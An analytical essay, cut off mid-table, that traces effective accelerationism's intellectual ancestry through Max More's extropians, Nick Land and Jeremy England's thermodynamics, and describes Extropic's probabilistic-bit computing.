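# The extropian and transhumanist roots of effective accelerationism

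## Extropianism and the Extropians mailing list, 1988 to 2006

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022, when Guillaume Verdon (under the name Beff Jezos), the pseudonymous Bayeslord and others started arguing that people should develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Its themes of growth, free markets, expansion into space and the physics of entropy closely resemble those of the extropians, a circle that the philosopher Max More led from 1988. Its ancestry is in dispute because this resemblance could come from borrowing, shared reading or chance.

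The extropians subscribed to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, but More introduced it as the name of a philosophy in a 1990 essay. More (2013) recalls in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that he applied it to philosophies of life that seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form, so acceleration was part of the definition from the start. The intended result is posthumans, beings free of disease, ageing and inevitable death.

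### Entropy and extropy

Entropy is a physical measure of disorder. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it is S = k log W, where k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic arrangements of a system's particles that would look the same from outside. Gas that fills a room evenly has vastly more such arrangements than gas in one corner, so its entropy is higher, and gas in a corner spreads out and does not return on its own. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases overall. A refrigerator or a living cell can still create order inside itself by raising the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much as it lowers its own. In the distant future, the universe may reach "heat death", a state with no differences left to drive any process.

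Tom W. Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth", but gave no unit or formula, so a physicist could not use it. Version 3.0 (More, 1998) dropped energy and described extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) added that no such force or entity exists and that he used the word "only as a metaphor" for everything that contributes to human flourishing. He also defined "extropic" as an adjective for actions, qualities or outcomes that embody or further extropy.

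The disclaimer matters for any comparison with e/acc, whose founders appeal to thermodynamics itself. An extropian who talked of fighting entropy might only have been talking about her own life. Romana Machado, who worked at Apple, put an essay online about five things anyone could do to fight entropy now. *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the *Observer*, lists them as looking after your mind, looking after your body, planning your finances, learning self-defence and signing a contract to have your body or brain frozen at death in the hope of later revival (cryonics) (McClellan, 1995). There was some interest in the real physics. More's 1996 reading list includes *Order Out of Chaos*, by the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, which deals with how order arises in systems far from equilibrium. But he left it out of the ten books he recommended first, and he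 based none of his principles on a thermodynamic argument.

### The journal, the institute and the list

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, and moved to Los Angeles in 1987 for a doctorate. James Hughes reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism* that More chose his new surname to remind himself to keep improving. In Los Angeles he met Bell, and they published the first issue of the journal *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988. According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, the print run was 50 copies, and the contents were a mix of life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and alternative social systems. More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute soon after. It opened an email list in 1991, held its first conference in 1994 and launched a website in 1996, which absorbed the paper magazine a year later.

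The institute was small when McClellan visited in 1995, with about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people reading the list. Its headquarters was an upstairs room in More's apartment, and More admitted that the institute was barely getting by. Members talked about privatising the oceans and the air, building a floating free state from old oil tankers, and "uploading", which meant transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

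The extropians were a small group, but they wrote a lot. Boyd Kane, who built *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, counts some 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over about eight years, on Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology, morality, AI and politics. The economist Robin Hanson worked on "idea futures", a market in which people bet on disputed claims and the price of a bet serves as a public estimate of the chance that the claim is true. Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai shared an interest in cryptography and digital money. *A Double Feature on the Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) notes that all three are often suspected of being Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. Other names from the archive include Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and Eliezer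 Yudkowsky, then in his teens.

The list's members did not agree on what an extropian was. When More said in July 1996 that he wanted to broaden the appeal of extropian ideas, Hanson replied on the list that he would rather find out what the members had in common, and that he had no interest in spreading an idea most of them did not care for. Another member, Kurt Rongey, saw this as one of the problems of starting a movement based on spontaneous order. More's documents are therefore good evidence of what he believed and what he hoped the others would believe, but weaker evidence of what the list's members actually believed.

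The board closed the institute in 2006, calling its mission "essentially completed", but the mailing list continued. Adrian Tymes, who posted before and after the closure, told Kane that the list had moved to a new platform after technical trouble. Kane's archive, including the later messages, contains 256,000 messages spanning 20 years. More now writes a newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, in which he pointed readers to an essay on effective accelerationism in 2024.

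### The Extropian Principles

Max More revised his principles repeatedly, most substantially in 1998. The table compares version 2.6, which he posted to the list in July 1996 for newcomers, with version 3.0.

| Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) | Main idea in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Remove limits on life, mind and growth |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Improve one's own body, mind and character |
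| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | Act on positive expectations, without blind faith |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Use technology to transcend natural limits |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Free speech, experiment, decentralised power |
| (none) | Self-Direction | Independence with personal responsibility |
| (none) | Rational Thinking | Question dogma, welcome criticism |

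Boundless Expansion is the principle that sounds most like e/acc. More called for more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan, the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, and expansion into the universe. He saw this as continuing an evolutionary process that led from mindless matter to increasingly powerful brains and then to science, and he said extropians should "sustain and quicken" it. He argued that growth doesn't need to be restrained, because market prices encourage people to conserve scarce resources and find substitutes, and space will supply energy and materials on a far larger scale. He sharply criticized an "apocalyptic environmentalism" that issues doomsday predictions and tries to stifle progress.

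More changed the principle less in 1998 than its new name suggests. He kept the line about expanding into the universe word for word and still saw no need to restrain growth. But he dropped the attack on doomsayers, changed the unlimited lifespan to an indefinite one, and replaced "the market price system" with "an effective economic system". He also added that extropians steer between complacence and recklessness. The 2003 summary of the principle also omits the universe and describes growth as proceeding "in healthy directions".

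The principle of Self-Transformation changed less. It covers moral and intellectual improvement as well as drugs, implants and life extension. In 1996 More coupled it with a fierce objection to the state deciding for people whether their self-experiments were safe. This principle shows that Extropianism was a philosophy of life before it was a programme for civilisation.

Dynamic Optimism, later called Practical Optimism, is the principle that people should act on hopeful expectations. More contrasted it with faith, by which he meant trust that God, the state or extraterrestrials will deliver a better future. He thought people could not sit back and let progress happen, and in 2013 he still insisted that transhumanists consider progress possible and desirable but not inevitable. The 1996 text also mentions a Singularity, a time when change becomes so fast and radical that nobody can foresee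 life beyond it, though only "in the eyes of some of us". More left that sentence out of the 1998 version.

Under the heading "Intelligent Technology", More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and, a few lines later, surging ahead. He kept both phrases in version 3.0 but added that extropians pursue technological advance for the good it does, not for its own sake.

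Spontaneous order is order that arises without a planner. More saw it in biological evolution, ecosystems, brains and especially free markets. He repeated Friedrich Hayek's argument that market prices carry more information than any group of experts could gather. He took the argument much further, writing that society was evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism "and democracy" towards a network of autonomous agents whose plans the market coordinates. On the list, Sandberg remarked that markets were only the application that interested many extropians most, or at least produced the most postings, and that spontaneous order also had implications for AI and medicine.

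Open Society eventually replaced it, though More first planned a different replacement. He told the list in August 1996 that he had chosen "Self-Ownership", and in a message that September he placed free markets and spontaneous order under that heading, along with personal responsibility, self-esteem, respect for others and self-direction. Most of these ideas went into Self-Direction in 1998, but the political part changed considerably. More wrote in version 3.0 that open societies protect criticism and experiment under the rule of law, that extropians can pursue their goals under many types of open social order, and that no economic structure is an ultimate end. He now drew on Karl Popper for his language of critical rationalism and piecemeal reform.

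How closely the extropians resemble e/acc therefore depends on the year. The 1996 text is much closer to e/acc than anything More published from 1998 on, because it includes cosmic expansion, a view of the market as a product of evolution, and scorn for prophets of doom.

### The proactionary principle

The institute's last big project was a rule for deciding about risky technologies, which came out of an online summit in 2004. Participants there criticised the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act against a possible harm before science has established cause and effect. In the first draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, More reversed the emphasis, arguing that people should weigh the losses from restricting a technology as carefully as its risks, and that the burden of proof should fall on those who want the restriction. Version 1.2, from July 2005, listed ten component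 rules, and that November he asked the mailing list for comments on a nearly final text.

Chlorine in drinking water is one of More's standard examples, and it shows how the rules work. Chlorine kills the germs that cause cholera and typhoid. It also reacts with organic matter in the water, and the by-products may be harmful in their own right. A regulator who followed the strong form of the precautionary principle would restrict chlorination on that suspicion and leave the water company to prove it safe. More's rules start from the other end:

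- Whoever wants to restrict chlorine must make the case for doing so.
- The regulator compares all the options, including substitutes and doing nothing, and counts the illness that would follow from untreated water.
- Germs count as fully as chemicals do, since a natural risk gets no special treatment.
- A proven threat (cholera) comes before a hypothetical one (the by-products).
- If the by-products still look both likely and serious, the remedy should match the size of the problem, which might mean a cap on them and not a ban on chlorine.
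- The regulator fixes a date to look at the decision again.

This argument is hard to fault as reasoning, but its use of history needs care. Critics of precaution often cite Peru's 1991 cholera epidemic, which they blame on officials who stopped chlorinating water for fear of the by-products. Tickner and Gouveia-Vigeant (2005), in *The 1991 Cholera Epidemic in Peru*, examined conditions in two Peruvian cities, interviewed researchers there and rejected that account. They blamed a more complex set of causes, including poor sanitation and poor separation of drinking water from waste.

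More (2006) claimed that his principle is not inherently biased against innovation or caution. That is hard to reconcile with its first rule, because a burden of proof deliberately favours one side and decides the cases where evidence is thin. Human extinction is the hardest of these cases. In his chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*, which he and Vita-More edited in 2013, More names superintelligent AI, runaway nanomachines and engineered viruses as possible causes, and wants people to discuss such dangers without obsessing over them. "Stopping progress to eliminate risk is itself risky," he writes, and his answer to engineered germs is to develop defences faster. His own priorities conflict on extinction by AI, which ranks low if proven threats come before hypothetical ones, because nobody has ever observed it, but high if preventing irreversible harm comes first.

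### Machine successors and the turn to risk

Max More expected people to merge with their machines. In 1996 he wrote of a "posthuman synthesis" in which humans and technology evolve together, so his posthumans are largely people who have changed. Others in his circle thought the machines might continue without humans.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would surpass their makers within decades and take over from them. He did not regard this as a catastrophe, because he saw the machines as humanity's offspring, carrying its culture forward in a faster medium than genes, and parents expect their children to succeed them. Humans who wanted to join them could move their minds into computers. The book was among the ten that More recommended first, though he cautioned that listing a book did not mean he fully agreed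 with it. In a later essay, "Pigs in Cyberspace", which More and Vita-More reprinted, Moravec doubted that uploading would preserve much. He wrote that a human mind that still needed a simulated body would plod among minds native to the computer like a deep-sea diver among dolphins. To compete, it would have to shed its human traits one by one.

The young Yudkowsky was in more of a hurry. In "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he first put online in 1996, he reasoned that a mind smarter than a human could design a still smarter one in less time, and so on, until progress went beyond human understanding. Because people were suffering and dying in the meantime, he wanted to reach that point as soon as possible. He held that humanity's one duty was to build something smarter than itself and leave the remaining problems to it. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* recalls him arguing on the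 list for such a fast explosion of machine intelligence. By March 1999 he was telling the list which of his T-shirt designs anyone could copy and which he reserved for "Yudkowskian Singularitarians".

Moravec was making a forecast and Yudkowsky was proposing a plan, but neither thought that intelligence had to stay human. e/acc's founders hold a version of this view, which they call posthumanism. Yudkowsky's version depended on the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also arrive at good goals. He abandoned that assumption in the early 2000s, concluding that competence and aims are separate and that the builders of a superintelligence would have to get its aims right before it outgrew them. The Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded in 2000 to bring about a superintelligence, became one of the first organisations to work on AI safety.

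Bostrom came to a similar worry through more academic work. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and by 2001, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of him, he was studying "existential risks" and writing that nanotechnology or machine intelligence might prevent humanity from reaching a transhuman future. He later popularised the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a powerful AI with a trivial goal. Reading the mailing list's archive, Tabarrok found that members had already covered much of today's argument about AI and extinction by 1996. Max More, who describes the shift among transhumanists towards these concerns, thinks attention to risk enriches the philosophy but that dwelling on catastrophe can make it seem inevitable.

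The AI safety movement, which e/acc opposes, thus came in good part from the same few hundred people. This complicates any claim that e/acc descends from extropianism. If e/acc belongs to the extropian family, so do its chief opponents, and their connection is better documented, since two of their leading thinkers were on the list.

### How the forecasts fared

The extropians' predictions that came with dates have done badly. In 1995 Drexler, Szabo and five others estimated when developments such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids would arrive, and Tabarrok reviewed their answers in 2023. Drexler did worst of the seven. He expected working molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. None of this has happened. He had done better in *Engines of Creation* (1986),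 where he foresaw a global hypertext system within a decade, which is a fair description of the World Wide Web. Dan Luu's *Futurist Predictions* scored the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, a keynote participant in the 2004 summit, at 7% accuracy. Luu attributed the failures to habits such as assuming that exponential trends must continue and overstating the facts.

The missed dates suggest that extropians were too confident in expecting quick results, especially in biology and space, though they don't show that the technologies are impossible. Events have come closest to what the old threads described in AI. Tymes, the veteran of both lists, told Kane that the mood of the AI discussion has changed because members used to treat self-improving AI as a hypothetical and can now point to systems that at least technically qualify.

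## The founding texts of effective accelerationism, 2022

Effective accelerationism appeared in May 2022, sixteen years after the Extropy Institute closed. Four people published a newsletter about it that month under their Twitter names: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Jezos also announced the movement on Twitter, in a post he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost" (a deliberately unserious post). According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the name was a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worries about the dangers of AI.

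On 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which set out the physics and economics behind the movement in a few dozen bullet points. Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, kept secret that he was Jezos until *Forbes* revealed it in December 2023, partly by comparing recordings of his voice.

Verdon gave his reasons later that month, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He had opened the anonymous account to try applying ideas from thermodynamics to societies and economies. Around the end of 2021, he saw pessimism about technology spreading online, with algorithms amplifying it. He thought this pessimism was "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in a bad future makes it more likely, and he wanted to start an optimistic movement that would spread the same way.

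### The stated sources

Jezos and bayeslord credit the physicist Jeremy England for their account of life and, in a footnote, Nick Land for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher and, in another footnote, praise the "network states" of the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan. For further reading they recommend bayeslord's posts and "the original post by Swarthy", a pseudonym that may belong to one of the four. They never mention More, extropy or the extropians.

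The founding texts mention transhumanism only as a contrast. They state that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and ...", and they criticise transhumanism as too centred on human beings. The contrast fits More, who expected people to merge with machines, better than it fits Moravec or the young Yudkowsky, who were ready for machines to take the lead.

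The omission of More is weak evidence either way, because Jezos and bayeslord describe the text as quickly put together. They also omit Friedrich Hayek, though their argument about markets and planners closely resembles his.

### Nick Land's accelerationism

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he had a cult following for his anti-humanism. One morning in spring 1994, he gave a talk called "Meltdown" to a conference audience still tired from the previous night's rave, according to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

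Land increasingly treated merchants, factory owners, states and laws, the usual subjects of histories of capitalism, as surface effects. In Epoch Magazine's account of his view, capitalism is driven by a loop in which economic and technical systems amplify each other at increasing speed. The loop leads to a "technocapital singularity", where markets, intelligence and machinery are so tightly joined that capitalism works like an inhuman circuit with no one in charge. The copy of "Meltdown" on the website Libarynth includes a row of dates that begins 1500, 1756, 1884 and ends 2008, 2010, 2011, so the gaps shrink from 256 years to one. The next line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* recounts how this vision, which once looked like fringe raving, won over technology billionaires and far-right thinkers.

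Land wasn't offering a programme that people could carry out. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he later compared the situation to brake failure, because events move too fast for institutions to decide anything about them.

The founding texts draw on Land beyond the footnote. Jezos and bayeslord name the technocapital singularity as the limit that e/acc wants to reach sooner, and Verdon's word "hyperstitious" comes from Land's circle at Warwick. The footnote mentions Land's "original founding text" without naming it. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) places the text in *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of Land's writings from 1987 to 2007. The collection includes "Meltdown", which fits the description.

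E/acc's founders left out Land's pessimism. Land expected the process to finish off humanity, while Verdon expects a "better and grander" future, and both founders have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. Their mood is closer to that of the extropians than to that of Land, whom they credit. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* draws the same contrast between Land and the Californian extropians. Both expected machines to supplant people, but the extropians worshipped intelligence, whereas Land seemed to hate the human condition. Ecstatic Integration goes further and calls Land's accelerationism a nihilist version of extropianism. That describes the likeness fairly, but it doesn't show that Land got his ideas from More.

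### From matter to markets

The *Notes* begin with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as the chemical energy in sugar. Dissipating free energy means degrading it into heat. England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation is that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well. Jezos and bayeslord take this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Something that copies itself adds consumers of free energy, so they think physics favours replication too. They treat evolution as a special case of the same principle.

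"Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" presents intelligence as the same kind of adaptation as evolution, but on a shorter timescale. Evolution adapts a species over many generations, while a brain can spot a useful pattern in seconds. The text supposes that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale. It also describes "meta-organisms", such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Under capitalism, it argues, resources flow to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation as a whole. It concludes that capitalism is a form of intelligence because capitalism finds and exploits opportunities much as a brain does.

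Jezos and bayeslord then use Fisher's theorem to argue that competition should be free. By this theorem, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in its members' fitness. Suppose half of an industry, by size, consists of firms growing at 10% a year and the other half of firms growing at 30%. The faster firms gain share, so the industry's average growth rate rises from 20%, at first by about one percentage point a year. If every firm grows at 20%, there is no variance and the average stays at 20%. They conclude that a civilisation should protect variety in everything it does.

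The theorem supports less than they want. "Fitness" here means only the rate of growth, so a fraud that spreads quickly counts as fit. Selection also uses up variance as the winners take over, and the theorem doesn't explain where new variance comes from. Finally, selection needs survivors. When a company fails, its competitors remain, but people who fear extinction by AI have in mind an experiment that would kill everyone and leave no population to improve.

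Jezos and bayeslord argue against central control because planners never have all the facts and use models too simple for a chaotic system. Even total surveillance wouldn't solve this, because planners would still have to reduce what they saw to models a human could understand. They also argue that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top affects everything below. Planners suppress variety to make their job easier, they say, and then the system stops adapting. They apply this argument to new technologies, including AI, and conclude that the market should be left to find the uses, without over-regulation.

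Max More had made much the same case in 1996 under the heading "Spontaneous Order", where he also compared markets to evolution and brains. The footnote on network states, which describes a hypothetical archipelago of small states competing for members and capital, recalls the extropians' idea of a floating free state made from old oil tankers.

But More was thinking of autonomous agents whose separate plans the market coordinates. Jezos and bayeslord judge the parts by their use to the whole, the "meta-meta-organism that is our civilization". They also base their case for markets on physics, which More never did. More took his argument from Hayek, whom libertarians read widely, so Jezos and bayeslord could have drawn on Hayek too, without borrowing from More.

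The last step is expansion into space. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, so a civilisation that wants to keep growing must leave it, and Jezos and bayeslord think that intelligence must move to non-biological bodies to reach the stars. More's principle of Boundless Expansion also included expansion into the universe. They aren't worried that the travellers might be "zombies", intelligent machines with no inner life, because they think such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They give no evidence for this, and if it is wrong, their future could be full of activity that nobody experiences.

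### England's inequality

In *Statistical physics of self-replication*, England (2013) worked out how much heat something must release to copy itself. He started from a rule about microscopic changes. A change that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same change running backwards, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A change that releases 10 kT of heat is therefore about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

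England then sorted the possible arrangements of the atoms into those with one replicator and its raw materials, and those with two replicators. When he averaged over all the paths between them, the exact rule became a minimum. The total entropy produced must be at least the logarithm of a ratio: the chance of going from one replicator to two, divided by the chance of going back. Over a short time, the first chance is proportional to the growth rate g, and the second to the rate d at which a copy decays back into its ingredients. This gives the inequality, with entropy in units of k:

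Q/T + ΔS ≥ ln(g/d)

Here ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system.

One of England's examples is an RNA molecule that copies itself about once an hour and decays about once in four years. Four years is roughly 35,000 hours, so g/d is about 35,000 and its natural logarithm is about 10.5. If ΔS is negligible, making each copy must release at least 10.5 kT of heat. In the 2012 draft of the paper, he puts this minimum at 7 kilocalories per mole and the heat the reaction releases at about 10, so the molecule works close to the limit. DNA is far more durable, so to copy itself as fast by the same reaction, it would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than the reaction can supply.

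The inequality therefore sets a minimum amount of heat that growth must release, but releasing more heat doesn't necessarily produce more growth. Two molecules could both copy themselves every hour and last four years, with one releasing 11 kT per copy and the other 1,100 kT. Both would satisfy the inequality, which gives the second no advantage. If fuel were scarce, the more wasteful molecule would probably lose. England calculated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat for its growth, and he found it remarkable that a cell could copy itself so efficiently.

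Under the rule behind the inequality, paths on which matter dissipates more heat are exponentially more likely than their own reversals. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that such paths are "exponentially more likely". This could mislead, because e/acc needs a comparison between one possible future and another, which the rule doesn't provide.

Even the minimum heat that copying must release is now in dispute. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that England's examples use the wrong kind of decay. The four-year figure is for RNA breaking down in water, which isn't copying in reverse. True reversal uses up pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, and can take as little as a minute per nucleotide when pyrophosphate is plentiful. England assumed that reversal is always slower than breakdown, but no law of physics guarantees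 this.

Kolchinsky also found a contradiction in the general formula. If each replicator turned back into its ingredients at a constant rate, the ingredients would have to form new replicators spontaneously at least as fast as the existing ones made copies, so they would hardly be replicators. Real organisms decay into something other than their ingredients, which avoids the contradiction, but then growth and decay are separate processes with no universal link to heat. *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) had similarly objected that a living thing's death isn't its birth in reverse. When Kolchinsky uses the actual death rate of *E. coli* in the formula, the minimum falls to 7.6 units of entropy per division, while the cell produces about 330 billion.

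### Whether the universe favours dissipation

Dissipative adaptation comes from another of England's papers, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), and this is the one that Jezos and bayeslord cite. It does compare rival outcomes from the same starting point. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong whose author accepts England's derivation, goes through the four terms that decide which outcome is likelier. An outcome has an advantage if:

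- it is closer to thermal equilibrium;
- the route to it is simple, and so also easier to reverse;
- the system dissipates more energy on average on the way there;
- the amount dissipated varies little from one path to another.

More dissipation therefore helps if everything else is equal, which it seldom is. The other terms depend on chemical details that nobody can calculate for a planet. England also stressed that his argument did not involve self-replication or natural selection. He expected driven matter to adapt whether or not anything in it could copy itself. The *Notes* thus add to his argument by claiming that the universe favours replication.

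The essay's examples show how little dissipation alone explains. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but if the tree dies, the bare soil produces about as much heat from the same sunlight. A dark forest does absorb somewhat more light than pale sand, so life can make a small difference. Mercury takes in roughly as much sunlight as the Earth and has no life. People do produce far more heat than a rock of the same mass, as Verdon remarks, but the sunlight that grew their food would have become heat anyway.

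England's theory fits the universe as a whole even less well, because it describes systems driven by an outside force, as the Sun drives the Earth, and as far as anyone knows nothing outside the universe is driving it. If the aim were simply to produce entropy, life would also be a poor way to do it. Most of the entropy in ordinary objects is in black holes, and dropping bacterial food into one produces vastly more entropy than letting bacteria eat it.

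England has made no known comment on e/acc. In his 2012 draft, however, he wrote that a physicist can't attribute any more agency to a bacterium's atoms than to those in the sugar it eats. This view is hard to reconcile with the "will of the universe" that Jezos and bayeslord want to follow.

### Two attitudes to entropy

The extropians saw entropy as the enemy, but they usually used the word as a metaphor for decay. Jezos and bayeslord mean the physical quantity, and they welcome it. In their account, life is favoured because it turns free energy into entropy faster. Verdon describes life as a sort of fire that seeks out fuel and grows.

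These attitudes are mostly about different parts of the same process. England estimates that when his dividing bacterium turns food and oxygen in the flask into a second cell, the flask's contents lose at most 10 units of entropy for each link in the new cell's proteins, while the surroundings gain 220 units as heat. The extropians valued order like that in the new cell. The founders of e/acc also point to the heat, but they too value local order and growth, since they want "greater and smarter civilizations". Neither group can have that order and growth without producing more entropy elsewhere.

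"Entropy reversal" therefore accurately describes e/acc only on a local scale. The founders of e/acc wouldn't want to reverse the growth of total entropy even if the second law allowed it, because they consider that growth the reason life has a future.

The two views would differ on waste. Suppose two data centres do the same computing, but one gives off ten times as much heat. An extropian would prefer the efficient one. The *Notes* opens by describing faster conversion of free energy into entropy as "more optimal", which makes the wasteful one look better. But when Jezos and bayeslord state e/acc's aim, they write that civilisations should convert free energy into "utility", which would favour the efficient data centre. They never define utility or give it a unit, and More's extropy has the same defect.

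## The company Extropic: its name and its computers, 2022 to 2026

Max More used the word "extropic" long before Guillaume Verdon had a company of that name. In his 2003 principles, More wrote of extropic societies, extropic thinking and "extropic individuals and institutions", meaning ones that further extropy. He still uses the word in the title of his newsletter.

The company did not explain its name in its 2023 funding announcement or in its main product announcements of 2025 and 2026, so the link to More is an inference from the word. The inference is fairly strong as far as vocabulary goes, because the word is rare, the extropians made it known, and Verdon knew enough about transhumanism to criticise it in e/acc's founding texts. But a physicist could coin "extropic" independently by changing the first syllable of "entropic", or pick it up in Silicon Valley without reading More. Even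 if Verdon borrowed the word deliberately, that wouldn't show that he adopted More's principles.

The company's name sounds extropian, but its funding announcement sounds more like Nick Land than like Max More. The announcement is titled "Extropic assembles itself from the future", opens as a transmission from that future, and calls the funding a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine". Land had described capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must assemble itself from its enemy's resources.

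### From quantum computing to noise

Extropic (2023) names only Verdon as having founded the company in 2022, and lists Trevor McCourt as chief technology officer. The two had met while working on TensorFlow Quantum, a software project for machine learning on quantum computers. Small disturbances, called noise, destroy the delicate states these computers calculate with. As the expected date of a useful quantum computer kept moving back, Verdon and several colleagues left to look for a kind of physics-based computing in which noise would be "an asset rather than a liability". McCourt had meanwhile gone to MIT for doctoral work on the role of noise in computers and living things.

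Extropic's own account of where its engineering came from does not include the extropians. The company's connection with e/acc is Verdon's interest in thermodynamics, which he applied to societies under the name Beff Jezos and to chips at Extropic.

Extropic announced a first funding round of $14.1 million, led by Kindred Ventures, on 4 December 2023, the month in which *Forbes* revealed that Verdon was Jezos. The individual investors included Balaji Srinivasan, whose network states Jezos and bayeslord had praised, and Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for trying to stop himself ageing, a very extropian goal. Many of the others, such as the heads of Shopify and the AI company Cohere, simply run technology companies.

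### How a thermodynamic computer works

Engineers normally drive transistors hard enough that the random motion of electrons doesn't affect the result. Thermodynamic computing uses this randomness. *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, in Communications of the ACM, presents the approach as a way to cut wasted energy. It suits generative AI because chatbots and image generators have to make random choices anyway. On a conventional chip, software calculates a list of probabilities and then picks from it at random. Extropic wants the circuit to make the random choice directly.

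The basic component is the pbit, or probabilistic bit, a circuit whose output voltage fluctuates randomly between a high level, read as 1, and a low level, read as 0. Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) likens it to a weighted coin that flips millions of times a second. A control voltage sets the weighting. At one extreme the output is always 0 and at the other always 1, and in between the chance of a 1 rises along an S-shaped curve. Anyone reading the output has to wait a moment between readings, until the circuit's state no longer depends on its previous one.

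A single pbit is only a random number generator. To make a computer, engineers connect many of them so that each pbit's control voltage depends on the current values of its neighbours. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) describes the control signal as a fixed bias plus a weighted sum of those values. Two neighbours tend to agree if the weight between them is positive and to differ if it is negative.

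Suppose that two pbits stand for two adjacent pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and that in the pictures the machine should imitate, the two pixels match 90% of the time. With no bias, the chance that a pbit becomes 1 when its neighbour is 1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−2J))

where J is the weight between them. Setting J to about 1.1 makes this 90%. When the neighbour is 0, the sign of the exponent flips and the chance of a 1 falls to 10%.

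Now start both pixels at black and let the pbits update in turn. After one round, the second pixel is still black with a probability of 82%. After ten rounds this has fallen to about 51%, and the pair has nearly forgotten where it started. From then on it is in each of its four states about this often:

| First pixel | Second pixel | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 45% |
| White | White | 45% |
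| Black | White | 5% |
| White | Black | 5% |

Reading the two voltages now gives one sample, in this case a two-pixel picture. A hundred samples would include about ninety matching pairs. The four percentages follow from the weight and the random flipping, so nobody had to calculate them.

Computer scientists call this procedure Gibbs sampling and have long run it in software on ordinary machines. Extropic expects to save energy by generating random bits using little energy and by having its pbits exchange signals only with others close by. A conventional chip spends most of its energy moving bits along wires.

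The method has a serious weakness, which is that the better the model fits the pictures, the longer the machine gets stuck on one kind of picture. If the two pixels had to match 99.9% of the time, each update would have only one chance in a thousand of breaking the match, so the pair would stay all black or all white for about a thousand updates at a stretch. The problem is far worse with pictures of clothes. There are many plausible shirts and shoes but almost nothing plausible in between, so a machine that starts with a shirt may practically never reach a shoe.

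In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) blame this tradeoff for the poor performance of earlier probabilistic computers. They borrow a remedy from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and replace the single model with a chain of up to eight. The first model receives random bits. Each model only has to produce a slightly cleaner picture close to the one it was given, so none has to move between shirts and shoes in one step.

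### The 10,000-fold estimate

The same paper, most of whose authors work at Extropic, is the source of the company's best-known claim, that its design could generate images with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. For the benchmark, Jelinčič and colleagues trained their model on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with every pixel reduced to black or white. They compared its output with that of several standard image generators, using a score for how closely generated pictures resemble real ones as a group.

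No thermodynamic computer took part in this comparison. The figures behind it have very different origins:

| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| How the control voltage sets the odds | Measured on a chip |
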